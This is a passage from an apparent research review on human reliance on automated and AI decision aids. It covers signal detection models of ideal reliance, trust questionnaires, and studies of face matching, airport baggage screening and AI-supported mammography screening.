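If they were, they moved it by 0.54 after one verdict and 0.60 after the other, when the ideal was 1.19 for both. The effect of making only half the ideal shift depends on the aid. In the example of the machine that is 93% accurate, an operator who did this would overrule it on 8% of trials and be right 91.2% of the time, which is worse than the machine alone. With the human aid who is 77% accurate, the same operator would be right 81.8% of the time, which is better than either the operator or the aid alone.

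Meyer and Kuchar describe older studies in which people also adjusted too little to their aids, though some participants kept responding to uninformative warnings. People seem to give good aids too little weight and worthless ones too much. The students in the soldier study also distinguished poorly between good and bad aids.

Two newer benchmark studies found similar results. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicated the inefficient use of aids in a security task. In *Leaving money on the table*, efficiency fell with harder tasks as well as with better aids, and the researchers attribute both losses to people not increasing their reliance enough. Efficiency can fall with better aids even if people don't become more suspicious of them. If the operator in the example makes only half of the ideal shift, they lose 0.2 percentage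 points with a 60% aid, 1.4 with a 77% aid and 2.3 with a 93% aid.

### Face matching with a highly accurate system

*Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) tested oversight of a more realistic aid. In five experiments, people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. They first worked alone, and then everyone except those in control groups saw a simulated system's decision before answering. The researchers based those decisions on the performance of a real face recognition network. Systems that were right more than 90% of the time clearly improved people's accuracy, but aided people consistently did worse than the system alone.

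With the best system, this result was close to inevitable. That system was right on 97.6% of pairs (two errors in 84), and under the contingent criterion model, an operator who is right 77% of the time could raise that accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. An experiment with such a system therefore mostly measures how willing people are to defer to it.

Participants' performance in the last experiment is harder to excuse. The system was right on 90.5% of pairs, and in one condition it erred only on pairs that more than 89% of people judge correctly. Its errors were therefore far easier to catch than the model's assumption of independence implies. If participants had accepted its 76 correct decisions and judged the other eight pairs as well as people usually do, they would have been right about 99% of the time. They couldn't know which eight decisions were wrong, but those pairs should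 have felt easy to judge. Yet participants often let the errors stand and overruled many correct decisions.

### Setting the aid's criterion for the pair

So far the aid's criterion has been fixed, but a designer can choose it. The criterion at which the aid makes the fewest errors is not always the best one for the pair. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, found this by modelling an operator who examines the evidence when an automated monitor raises an alarm. The pair's performance depended heavily on how the monitor's criterion interacted with the operator's way of working.

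In an invented example, an aid and an operator both have a d' of 2, and half of the photographs contain a soldier. The operator examines only the photographs that the aid flags and uses the best criterion for them. When the aid's criterion is neutral, the aid alone is right 84% of the time and the pair about 87%. If the designer makes the aid's criterion half a standard deviation more lenient, the aid alone drops to 81%, but the pair rises to almost 89%. The pair improves because the operator can reject the aid's false alarms but never sees the photographs it misses.

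This calculation leaves out a drawback of lenient aids. *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems* (Swanson, 2010) describes research suggesting that people begin to ignore aids that raise too many false alarms, as many do with smoke detectors. Swanson's own experiment compared four aids with the same d' of 2. One always gave a verdict and was right 84% of the time. The other three gave no verdict when the evidence was unclear, and were right on 90% to 96% of the verdicts they gave. All four helped people find targets, and the more selective aids tended to help slightly more.

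### Pooled evidence

Designers often use a rule of thumb from Wickens and Dixon's 2007 synthesis of earlier studies. As Swanson reports it, people do worse with an aid that is less than 70% reliable than with no aid. An experiment by Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, fits this rule. Aids that were 85% and 96% reliable improved performance, but one that was 60% reliable did not.

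The ideal operator has no such threshold, since any aid that beats chance carries some information. But for an operator who is right 77% of the time alone, a 60% aid adds at most 0.8 percentage points and a 70% aid at most 3.3. An experiment could easily miss the 0.8-point gain even if participants used the aid perfectly. An aid can do harm only if people give it too much weight or lose something by attending to it. An operator who treated the 60% aid as though it were 77% reliable would be right only 75% of the time. So the 70% figure describes how people typically use aids in the tasks researchers have studied, and it probably depends on the operator's own ability, since a 70% aid would add little for someone who is right 95% of the time.

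*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest synthesis of work on AI, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI where the AI was better. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, more of them will presumably fall into the second group, at least while a person makes the final decision, as one did in over 95% of the systems analysed.

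Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves. In one study they use as an example, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When classifying images of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%. The 90% is higher than the contingent criterion model allows, since an ideal operator with those accuracies would reach only about 84% in a two-way choice with independent errors. But some participants also read descriptions of how accurate the AI was on each type of image, and people and the AI may have struggled with different birds. An operator who knows where an aid tends to fail can exceed the model's optimum, which is a ceiling only under the model's assumptions.

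In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) set out formal conditions for such gains without assuming normal distributions or any particular way of thinking. If the operator always accepts an answer on which both agree, the pair beats the aid only when the operator corrects more of the aid's wrong answers than they overturn right ones. In the example of the 93% machine, the ideal operator corrects a wrong answer on 1.1% of trials and overturns a right one on 0.6%. The operator who makes half of the ideal shift corrects more wrong answers, on 3.1% of trials, but overturns right ones on 5.0%. Campagner and colleagues also analysed seven clinical cases and found a "dominance trap", in which a large advantage for the AI makes people less ready to correct it.

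*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) suggests instead that people overrule the aid too often. It reanalyses ten datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The AI was right 77% of the time. People switched to its answer in only 34% of the cases where it disagreed with them and was right, and kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where it disagreed and was wrong.

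If we treat correct advice as the target, as in the signal detection view described earlier, these averages imply a d' of about 0.4 and a criterion of about +0.6. People could barely tell good advice from bad, and they leaned towards rejecting both. The AI was right in about 21 of every 34 disagreements, and people's final answers were right in 17 or 18. They would have been right more often if they had always taken the AI's advice.

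### Whether two people do better

Several of the rules that Bartlett and McCarley tested come from research on people deciding in pairs. Bahrami and colleagues (2010), for example, proposed the coin-flip and best-decides rules for two human partners. McCarley found human pairs more efficient than people with an automated aid.

People can come closer to the optimum with a human partner than with a machine even if they listen to both equally. Researchers often measure efficiency as the square of observed d' divided by ideal d'. By that measure, an operator who makes half of the ideal shift is 89% efficient with a person who is 77% accurate but only 80% efficient with a machine that is 93% accurate. Part of the difference could come from how closely matched the partners are, since a human partner is often about as good as the operator and a strong aid is better. Two people working together can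 also persuade each other, while an operator with an aid does all the adjusting.

Research on faces suggests that both human and automated aids provide information that people could use to improve their judgements. Carragher and Hancock cite studies in which averaging many people's judgements of a pair of faces gave better results than the best individuals, and others in which a weighted average of human and algorithmic judgements did better than either alone. In all of these studies, the judges worked independently and a formula combined their answers.

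Berger and colleagues tested a simpler way to keep judgements independent. If a person and the AI agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. In simulations with the ten sets of data, this beat giving people the AI's advice by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. When the AI was right in a disagreement, the second person sided with it in 71% of cases, so these cases were not too hard for people to get right. People who received the AI's advice changed their minds less than half as often.

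The second person was no better at judging the AI, however, and rejected only 47% of its wrong answers. On average, these tie-breakers were right in about 21 of every 34 disagreements, the same as the AI would have been alone. Most of the benefit apparently came from adopting the AI's answer more often. Using a tie-breaker also takes a second person's time in 22% to 49% of cases.

These results do not separate the effect of having a human partner from the effect of having an equal partner. Experimenters could separate the two by varying only the source label and calculating efficiency under each label. Source labels had small effects in most of the later experiments, which suggests that the difference in efficiency would shrink considerably.

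### Different causes, the same shortfall

A benchmark measures how much accuracy an operator loses but not why. Suppose three operators, each right 77% of the time on their own, work with a machine that is right 93% of the time. The first believes the machine is right only 78% of the time and shifts the criterion by the ideal amount for such an aid. The second knows the machine's accuracy but believes their own is just as high. The third judges both accuracies correctly but adjusts too little. All three shift their criterion by about 0.88 instead of 1.75, so they give the same answers and end up equally far below the optimum.

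In Dzindolet and colleagues' framework, the first operator underrates the aid, the second overrates themselves, and the third has no mistaken belief to correct, so they need different remedies.

Operators may also fall short of the optimum for reasons that the calculation ignores. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that their participants disregarded the aid's strength ratings to save effort. The participants were paid a flat $10, so a few more correct answers may not have been worth the trouble. In a later study, *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley changed how the aid displayed its judgements, but people relied on it no differently. An operator who has to answer for a missed tumour may also consider a miss worse than a false alarm, and will then look inefficient by a standard that counts both equally.

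An experimenter couldn't distinguish the three operators by their answers alone. The experimenter would also have to ask them how often they think the machine is right and how often they think they are right themselves.

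## What questionnaires show about trust in aids

A questionnaire can distinguish operators who give the same answers in a detection task for different reasons, but only if it covers the beliefs behind those answers. Most trust questionnaires ask about the aid and leave out what operators think of their own ability.

### What the questionnaires ask

Researchers have measured trust in automation in more than 30 ways, according to a 2021 review by Kohn and colleagues that Patton cites. The best-known measure is a questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate 12 statements about a system on a seven-point scale. Some statements express trust (the system is dependable) and others express distrust (the system is deceptive). Researchers can combine the answers into one score or score trust and distrust separately.

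*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires about AI use, reports that McGrath and colleagues tested this scale with current AI applications and developed a three-item version. Scores on both versions changed when the researchers made a system more or less trustworthy. Scores on the short version also predicted whether people intended to rely on the system, though people don't always act on their intentions.

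Answering twelve questions would interrupt a detection task, so researchers who want to follow trust from minute to minute often use a single rating. Participants might move a slider to show how much they agree with the statement "I can trust the automated detection system". This takes a few seconds, but researchers can't check the rating against the aid's record the way they could check the error forecasts in the soldier study.

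The questionnaire in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* asks about automation in general. One part measures high expectations and the other measures all-or-none thinking. In two studies, participants filled it in, worked with imperfect aids and rated their trust in them. Scores on the two parts were not closely related. All-or-none thinking predicted how much trust people lost after the aid made errors, but high expectations did not. The researchers concluded that all-or-none thinking may be the better measure of the perfect automation schema.

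This result weakens the link between the soldier forecasts and the schema, since the forecasts measured only expectations. The questionnaire can't show whether people judge machines more harshly than each other, because it has no matching questions about human advisers.

Gibson, Capiola and colleagues point out that the questionnaire has shown poor internal consistency: people's answers to items on the same topic did not agree well. Such noise weakens correlations, so the two studies might have missed a small effect of high expectations on lost trust. Gibson and colleagues wrote a more consistent version. It predicted opinions of a system's trustworthiness, intentions to rely on it and willingness to endorse its use about as well as the original did, but these outcomes don't show what people did with advice.

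### Relative trust

Suppose two operators both rate their trust in an aid at 7 out of 10, and one rates their self-confidence at 9 while the other rates it at 4. Their trust scores are the same, but the framework of Dzindolet and colleagues predicts that only the less confident operator will rely on the aid. To account for self-confidence, Lee and Moray subtracted it from trust, which gives these operators scores of −2 and +3. This difference, called relative trust, is the trust rating that comes closest to perceived utility.

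*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* tested how well trust in an aid predicts what people gain from it. The 160 participants judged 40 pairs of faces alone and then 40 more with a simulated face recognition system. Before the second set, the researchers told them the system was right 95% of the time and showed them three of its decisions, including a mistake. Participants then rated their trust in the system before starting the second set.

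People averaged 82.2% accuracy alone and 91.3% with the system, which was 95% accurate by itself. The researchers measured each person's gain as a share of the improvement possible, so going from 26 correct answers out of 40 to 33 counted the same as going from 36 to 38. The table shows how strongly each rating correlated with this gain, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Rating before the aided task | Correlation with gain |
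|---|---|
| Trust in the system | .18 |
| Confidence in oneself | −.17 |
| Relative trust (trust minus self-confidence) | .32 |
| Estimated accuracy of the system | .25 |
| Estimated accuracy of oneself | −.11 |
| Difference between the two estimates | .27 |

Relative trust predicted the gain considerably better than trust alone. Part of the reason may be that people who rated the system highly also tended to rate themselves highly. Some people are generous with their ratings, and subtracting one rating from the other removes this tendency. Even so, a correlation of .32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in gain between people. The correlation also depends on the aid being good. If the aid had been less accurate than the participants, those with the highest relative trust would probably have lost the most.

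Participants estimated on average that they had been right 64% of the time, when the true figure was 82%, and that the system would be right 88% of the time. They underestimated both accuracy rates, their own by more, so they overestimated the system's advantage. Dzindolet and colleagues had expected them to be overconfident instead.

According to the contingent criterion model, an ideal operator with these average beliefs would overrule the system on about one pair in 500. The published averages imply that participants overruled it on nearly four out of every 40 pairs, correcting about 1.1 of its two errors but overturning about 2.6 of its correct decisions. So a low opinion of the system, or a high one of themselves, can't explain most of the shortfall. On average, participants were more like the operator who has no mistaken belief but adjusts too little. However, 25 of them said they were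 better at the task than the system, and they gained much less from it.

Participants seem to have expected the shortfall. They predicted that they would be right 81.5% of the time with the system's help, but that the system alone would be right 88% of the time. They may have known that they would overrule it too often, or they may not have noticed that the two figures would be the same if they simply followed its advice.

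The researchers also asked participants whether they would rather see a computer system's decisions or another person's if they did the task again. About 79% chose the system. They went on to make a median of 58% of the possible improvement, compared with 40% for those who preferred a person. In data the same laboratory collected in 2021, only half of the 101 participants preferred the system, although it was slightly more accurate. The researchers suggest that the sample decisions may have impressed the later group, or that attitudes to such systems changed between 2021 and 2023. In the 2021 study, the question came after the task, so a good experience with the system could have caused the preference. The question also didn't specify how skilled the other person would be, which seems to matter a great deal when people compare human and automated advice.

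### Ratings when an aid improves or gets worse

If trust ratings show how people judge an aid, they should change when the aid's reliability changes. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues tested this over 300 trials in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*. Participants saw the aid's advice and then judged whether an image was mostly blue or mostly orange. For one group, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% in six equal blocks, and for another it fell from 100% to 50%. In a second experiment, a third group used an aid that started at 70% reliability, reached 100% in the fourth block and stayed there. Participants rated their trust every ten trials but never learned whether an answer was correct.

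In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) repeated the two 50-point changes with 80 people, but had them answer before they saw the advice. This let the researchers measure reliance directly, as the share of disagreements in which participants switched to the aid's answer. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) gave another 80 participants the correct answer after every trial.

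| Study | Aid's reliability | Trust ratings | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rittenberg and colleagues | Rose from 50% to 100% | Fell | Accuracy rose |
| Rittenberg and colleagues | Fell from 100% to 50% | Began high, then fell | Accuracy fell |
| Rittenberg and colleagues | Rose from 70% to 100% | Rose, then levelled off | Accuracy stayed between 80% and 85% |
| Holland and colleagues | Rose from 50% to 100% | No clear change | Switching tended to rise |
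| Holland and colleagues | Fell from 100% to 50% | No clear change | Switching tended to fall |
| Holland and Neyedli, with feedback | Rose or fell by 50 points | Steady, but higher in the group that began with the reliable aid | Accuracy followed reliability |

Trust ratings did not match behaviour. People whose aid improved from 50% accuracy reported declining trust in it even as their performance improved. Those whose aid started at 70% reported more trust as it improved but benefited little from it, although copying its answers would have made them right every time in the last three blocks. Rittenberg and colleagues think a bad start may do lasting damage to trust. Trust still depended on the aid's initial performance when people received feedback, which is consistent with this explanation.

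Holland and colleagues found modest changes in reliance. Switching rose by roughly ten percentage points in one group and fell by roughly 15 in the other, while the aid's reliability changed by 50 points. Neither trend was statistically significant alone, though the difference between them was. With 40 people in each group, small changes in trust could also have gone unnoticed.

People relied more on an improving aid without trusting it more, even though nobody told them when it was right. This could happen without any change in their attitude, because people are usually less sure of their wrong answers and so give them up more easily. Suppose an operator is right 70% of the time alone and makes errors independently of the aid. The operator is then wrong in 30% of disagreements with an aid that is right half of the time, and in all disagreements with a perfect aid. In the datasets that Berger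 and colleagues reanalysed, people switched to the AI's answer in 34% of disagreements when the AI was right and 20% when it was wrong. An operator who always behaved like this would switch in 24% of disagreements with the 50% aid and 34% with the perfect one. This ten-point increase is about as large as the one Holland and colleagues observed.

The rises in accuracy are even weaker evidence that people relied on the aid more, because anyone who gives advice some fixed weight will do better as the advice improves.

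### Why ratings and reliance come apart

The invented operator could honestly report the same trust throughout, because the rating concerns the aid in general. Whether they switch answers depends on the trial, especially on how sure they are of their first answer. An overall rating can't capture this, even if the operator gives one every ten trials. Similarly, in face matching, someone who believes the system is far better than they are overall may still feel certain of their own answer about a particular pair of faces.

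Trust ratings also leave out people's confidence in themselves unless researchers ask about it separately and combine the two ratings, as in relative trust. Patton's third experiment, on detecting hostile ships, supports combining them because automation use was related to changes in the difference between trust and self-confidence. Use was also related to how hard people found the task.

The timing of a questionnaire adds to the problem. In the face-matching study, 30 participants said beforehand that they did not trust the system to help them, but 14 of them said afterwards that it had helped. A single rating, taken before or after the task, would have missed this change. Timing is unlikely to explain the results of Holland and colleagues, however, because they measured trust throughout.

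People sometimes rely on a source for reasons unrelated to how good they think it is. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted AI less than human experts but used it more, because it was always available and nobody would judge them for asking.

Patton collected published correlations between people's trust ratings and their use of automation. They ranged from −.23 to .71 and averaged .15, so trust accounted for about 2% of the differences in use. The highest came from a study of six people, so the true range is probably narrower. The average may understate how closely any one operator's use follows their trust. If one person gives a 5 to the same level of trust that another rates a 7, comparing people will hide part of the relationship, even if each of them relies more on an aid when their own trust rises.

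*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), the published version of this review, also covers experiments that varied an aid's reliability. Trust ratings rose twice as fast with reliability as use of the aid did. Holland and colleagues instead found that behaviour changed with reliability but trust ratings did not. The reliability of their aids changed gradually, by ten points at a time, which may be harder to notice than the difference between a good aid and a bad one. Whatever the cause, researchers can't assume that ratings exaggerate or understate changes in reliance by a constant amount.

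### Should trust ratings stand in for reliance?

Researchers still disagreed about this in 2026. Raees and Papangelis take the stricter view that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately, partly because people may have to rely on a system they don't trust. They prefer the measures described earlier, which use cases where a person's first answer differs from the advice. Twenty of the 22 studies they reviewed also collected subjective ratings, such as confidence, trust or usefulness, so the disagreement is mainly about what to conclude from the ratings.

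A study of army pilots supports their position. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 pilots handle four simulated flight tasks at once, with automation available for each. Neither the pilots' general tendency to trust automation nor their scores on Jian's scale predicted how much they used it, though 17 people are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The pilots were more likely to hand some tasks to the automation than others, and to accept an offer of automation when their workload was high. They used the automation about equally whether it was 70% or 90% reliable, so their behaviour reflected little about the automation itself.

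The best recent evidence that trust ratings predict behaviour comes from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). People who scored higher on a trust questionnaire followed an AI system's advice more often, with a correlation of .425. That accounts for about 18% of the differences between people, compared with 2% in Patton's review. The questionnaire may have predicted behaviour better because it asked about intentions, which are closer to behaviour, as well as beliefs. The researchers interpret it as a measure of "subjective reliance".

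The content of the questions seems to matter in other studies too. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment on advice from conversational AI, trust in the system's competence predicted whether people relied on it, but the other kinds of trust in the analysis did not. Muir and Moray's plant operators also based their trust mainly on competence. A scale that mixes statements about reliability with others about deception and integrity may therefore predict reliance less well than a plain question about how often the aid is right.

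Even if a trust rating perfectly predicted how much people rely on an aid, it would not show whether that reliance was appropriate. *Beyond AI Literacy* defends trust scales as a way to study trust, but notes that a high or low score is not evidence of good judgement. To assess judgement, researchers need to know whether people's trust changes with evidence about the system and whether their actions suit the risks.

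Part of the disagreement comes from using "trust" for both an attitude and a behaviour. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, report that people who found out the correct answers learned to "trust" helpful AI advisers more than unhelpful ones, meaning that helpful advisers persuaded them 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21%. Without feedback, a consistently wrong adviser persuaded people 48% of the time and a consistently right one 38%. These percentages measure people's choices, which alone can't show whether they thought more highly of the wrong adviser.

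*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* raises the broader objection that comparing trust with a system's trustworthiness makes much less sense when people are still working out what they want, or when nobody can say which advice was correct. The comparison does make sense when the options are known and each answer is right or wrong, as in most detection tasks. A photograph either contains a soldier or doesn't, so an experimenter can count how often the aid and the operator are right.

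## Evidence from trained professionals and working systems

Outside the laboratory, nobody may ever learn whether an operator was right. Airport staff don't open most of the bags that a screener clears, and a cancer that a radiologist misses may go unnoticed for years. Employers also rarely assign aids to staff at random, so two groups may perform differently because they had different bags or patients. But studies of students and online volunteers can't show how people use an aid after long practice, when targets are rare and a mistake can kill someone. Some researchers compromise by testing professionals in the laboratory, which removes the real stakes but lets the researchers use only images whose correct answers are known.

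### Airport screeners and novices

In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (2019), Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues gave 30 certified airport screeners and 31 students 265 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a gun or a knife. Half of each group had an aid, which they could set to give only a verdict, to put a red frame around the suspicious object as well, or to do nothing. The aid was right 75% of the time. It never missed a bag with a weapon, but it raised false alarms and sometimes framed the wrong object in a bag with a weapon. Participants knew only that it might sometimes fail.

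The table gives the main results. The rows for people who ignore the aid are estimated from the unaided groups' hits and false alarms, assuming that the aid's two kinds of error were equally common.

| | Screeners | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| d' without the aid | 2.29 | 1.15 |
| d' with the aid | 2.33 | 1.49 |
| Agreed when the aid reported a weapon | 76% | 58% |
| Would have agreed while ignoring the aid | 62% | 41% |
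| Agreed when the aid reported no weapon | 96% | 88% |
| Would have agreed while ignoring the aid | 94% | 89% |

Novices clearly improved with the aid but still performed far worse than unaided screeners. Screeners did not improve, yet they agreed with the aid more often than novices did. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that screeners could better estimate the aid's accuracy and used it to confirm their own decisions, while novices used it as a guide.

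A simpler explanation is that screeners found more of the weapons by themselves, so they would have agreed with the aid more often even if they had never looked at it. This is the overlap problem described earlier. By the estimates in the table, the aid's alarms raised agreement by about 14 percentage points among screeners and 17 among novices, so screeners don't seem to have been more willing than novices to follow the aid.

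The aid changed the screeners' criterion but left their d' almost the same. Those who had it reported about 84% of the weapons instead of 76%, but they also stopped about 9% of the harmless bags instead of 6%. If they had cleared every bag that the aid cleared and otherwise judged as before, their d' would have risen much further, to about 2.9, provided that their false alarms were independent of the aid's. But nobody had told them that the aid never missed a weapon, and assuming so would have been a serious risk.

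Screeners and novices reported similar trust, averaging 4.3 and 4.0 on a seven-point scale. Novices who reported more trust agreed with more of the aid's alarms (a correlation of .56). The correlation among screeners was −.06, but this is weak evidence that trust ratings again failed to predict behaviour. Only 12 screeners used the aid, since three others kept it switched off, and with so few people the true correlation could be anywhere from about −.6 to .5. Agreement also depended heavily on skill, which would hide any effect of trust.

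The screeners averaged only 16 or 17 months on the job, but that may be enough for this task. Chavaillaz and colleagues cite a four-year study of 5,717 screeners in which computer-based training brought large gains up to about 50 hours and smaller ones after that. Guns and knives are also among the easier targets to find. Homemade bombs vary widely in form and can look almost exactly like ordinary electronics, according to *A Benchmark Dataset for Concealed Improvised Explosive Device Detection*, and Hättenschwiler and colleagues found in 2018 that screeners did benefit from automated explosives detection. Professionals may therefore gain little from an aid only when they can already do the task well without it.

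### Rare targets

In the experiment, half the bags held a weapon, a far higher share than at an airport. The aid raised a false alarm on about a quarter of the harmless bags, and about four in five of its alarms were for bags with weapons. If one airport bag in a thousand held a weapon, the same aid would stop about 250 harmless bags for every weapon. It would distinguish weapons from harmless items just as well, but a screener who checked its alarms would find almost all of them false.

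Rarity also changes the operator's best criterion. For an operator with a d' of 2.3 who considers both errors equally serious, the best criterion would be three standard deviations stricter than when half of the bags hold weapons, and the operator would find only about 3% of the weapons. If missing a weapon is a thousand times worse than searching a bag needlessly, the best criterion returns to where it was when half of the bags held weapons. The operator then finds about 87% of the weapons but stops one harmless bag in eight. An airport therefore has to decide how many needless searches it would accept to find one more weapon before it can judge whether its screeners use an aid well.

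Chavaillaz and colleagues used equal numbers of harmless and dangerous bags because earlier research suggested that the proportion affects people's criterion but not their d'. This makes it reasonable to compare d' across groups. But how often people agree with an aid depends on their criterion, so the agreement rates in the table probably wouldn't hold at a checkpoint, where dangerous bags are rare.

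Breast screening has the same difficulty. Radiologists in screening programmes look at hundreds of images a week, most without any sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites a Swedish trial in which radiologists with AI support called back 22 of every thousand women for further tests. About six of the 22 had cancer. Although the false-alarm rate was only 1.5%, more than two-thirds of the women called back did not have cancer.

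### Radiologists and wrong advice

In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues asked 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal and emergency medicine to diagnose eight patients from chest X-rays. Each X-ray came with advice written by human experts, which was wrong for two of the eight patients. Half of the participants were told the advice came from an AI system, and the other half were told it came from an experienced radiologist.

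Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from AI. The label affected their ratings about half as much as the correctness of the advice did. Yet neither group's diagnoses differed significantly between the labels. The experiments with volunteers found a similar gap between how people rated advice and how they used it. Still, the margin of error was wide, and radiologists' odds of a correct diagnosis could have differed between the labels by a factor of about two.

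Gaube and colleagues also looked for individuals who were easily misled. Each radiologist received two pieces of wrong advice, and 28% gave a wrong diagnosis both times, while another 28% were right both times. This is weak evidence that some radiologists are more gullible than others, because if all of them had a 50% chance of being misled each time, a quarter would be wrong on both cases and a quarter right on both. Nobody diagnosed the patients without advice, so the advice may not have caused some of the errors.

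Radiologists' lower opinion of AI may not have lasted. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians rated advice higher when it was labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human. They were most accurate when the advice supposedly came from an AI and included markings on the X-ray. Physicians who didn't specialize in the task benefited most, as novices did in the baggage experiment. Because all of the advice was correct, the experiment couldn't show whether physicians trusted the AI too much.

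*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they were told was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which presumably built confidence in the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall on the 40 mammograms |
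|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column is calculated from the published rates, weighted by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. Copying every suggestion would have given 70%. Inexperienced radiologists did worse because they rejected about a fifth of the right suggestions and corrected only a fifth of the wrong ones. Dratsch and colleagues describe the drop in all three groups as automation bias. The difference between the first two columns shows that the suggestions strongly influenced the radiologists, but because no group worked unaided, there is no way to tell how many of the errors the suggestions caused. Experience helped radiologists recognise wrong suggestions, but even the very experienced corrected fewer than half of them.

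AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study that made the missing comparison, published in July 2026 by a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers judged 60 cases alone and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. Readers found a median of 71% of the cancers the tool had missed when they worked alone, but only 39% when they used the tool. When the tool had marked something harmless, readers cleared 39% of the women, up from 21% without it.

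So the readers often dismissed the tool's false alarms, but its misses led them to miss many cancers. They may have taken the absence of a mark as reassurance. Low scores may also have reassured them, because the tool gave each mark a score of up to 100 and displayed any mark that scored 10 or more. Alternatively, readers may have been less inclined to call women back the second time, which would reduce both hits and false alarms. A group that judged the cases twice without AI would distinguish between these explanations.

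Eye-tracking somewhat supported the idea that readers searched less carefully. On the cancers that the tool missed, they fixated on 0.44 points per second instead of 0.47, and for slightly less time. These changes are tiny compared with the loss of nearly half of the detections, so readers may have looked at many of the cancers and decided they weren't cancer. The mix of cases also exaggerates how much harm the tool would do in practice, because the researchers needed enough errors to study and so the tool was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases.

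### AI as a second or third reader

Breast screening offers something close to a natural comparison between a machine and a human colleague, because many programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram and some now use AI for part of this work. MASAI, the Swedish trial mentioned above, was the first randomised trial of AI software in a mammography screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results for nearly 106,000 women randomly assigned to standard screening or screening with AI.

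In the AI group, a program scored each examination from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The program also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports a 44% reduction in reading work, which implies that only one radiologist read nearly nine in ten examinations.

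Screening with AI found 80.5% of the known cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening. (Medical researchers call this hit rate "sensitivity", which is different from d'.) The false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups, so screening with AI did not find more cancers merely by calling back more healthy women. Its d' was about 3.0, compared with about 2.8 for standard screening.

These hit rates depend on what counts as a known cancer. The researchers counted cancers found at screening and those diagnosed later, before the next screening or within two years. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening. But the rate of later cancers was only about 0.2 per thousand lower with AI, which could easily be chance. Most of the additional 1.4 cancers per thousand would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within the two years. They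 may have been dangerous cancers at an early stage, or cancers that would never have caused harm. The expert panel favours the first explanation because most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

The trial is good evidence that one radiologist using this program can do at least as well as two radiologists on most examinations. It is much weaker evidence about trust, because the program both set how many radiologists read each mammogram and gave them advice. The first role makes better use of radiologists' time whatever they think of the program, and comparing the two groups can't separate its effect from that of the advice. The radiologists may have ignored good advice or accepted bad advice even though screening did better overall.

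Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, shows more closely how professionals treat each source. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that two radiologists and an AI program judged the mammograms of 54,991 women, and that the radiologists did not see the program's results. If any of the three flagged a woman's examination, a panel discussed whether to call her back. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues compared the panels' decisions according to which of the three had flagged the examination.

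| Flagged by | Examinations | Women called back | Cancers found | Share of women called back who had cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% |
| Both radiologists but not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% |
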